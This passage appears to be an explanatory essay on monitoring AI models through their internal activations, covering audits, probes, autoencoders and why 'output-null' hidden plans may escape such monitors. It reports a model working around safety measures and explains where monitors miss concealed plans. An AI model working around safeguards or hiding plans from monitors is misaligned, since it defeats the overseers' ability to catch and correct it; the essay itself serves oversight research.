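Anthropic already reads activations when it examines new models. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes large-scale monitoring of activations in transcripts from reinforcement learning. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, an automated pipeline flagged transcripts using a 99th-percentile cutoff. Investigators also used an earlier version of the model to describe activations in words, and gave more weight to concepts that recurred across positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoders in the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6 and plan to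 include them in future audits.

Monitoring a model in use is a different task. Anthropic reports that monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 inside the company caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety measures. The model had already taken these actions, so a monitor that reads only text might also catch them. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the most advanced monitoring of agents as text-based, and cite OpenAI's review of actions and written reasoning. Some production systems do use probes, including one that defends against attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

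Hollinsworth and colleagues think developers' current monitoring is inadequate. They recommend probes for any risky model, partly because probes cost far less to run than a second large language model. Developers also have to be careful about how they use the results, because training a model against a monitor may make that monitor less reliable.

### What the geometry hides

Output-null information is hidden from tools that work through the output, such as the logit lens or a list of next-token probabilities, but not from a tool that reads the whole vector. An output-null plan can affect a later word only through attention, so some attention head must receive a different input when the plan is present. A monitor with access to the same vectors can measure that difference.

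The plan's size may be a bigger obstacle than its direction. If the plan's part of the activation vector is a tenth as long as the rest and perpendicular to it, it makes up about 1% of the squared length. An autoencoder that already leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained can omit the plan with little added error. A probe can amplify a weak signal, but only if other activity along the same direction doesn't obscure it and the training examples are good enough to identify that direction.

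A monitor also has to read activations at the right token, since the plan may be stored at an earlier one. Hollinsworth and colleagues' follow-up questions may help, because answering them can make the model retrieve information from earlier in the text. But a question about hidden tasks might not make the model retrieve the word it plans to rhyme with "grab it".
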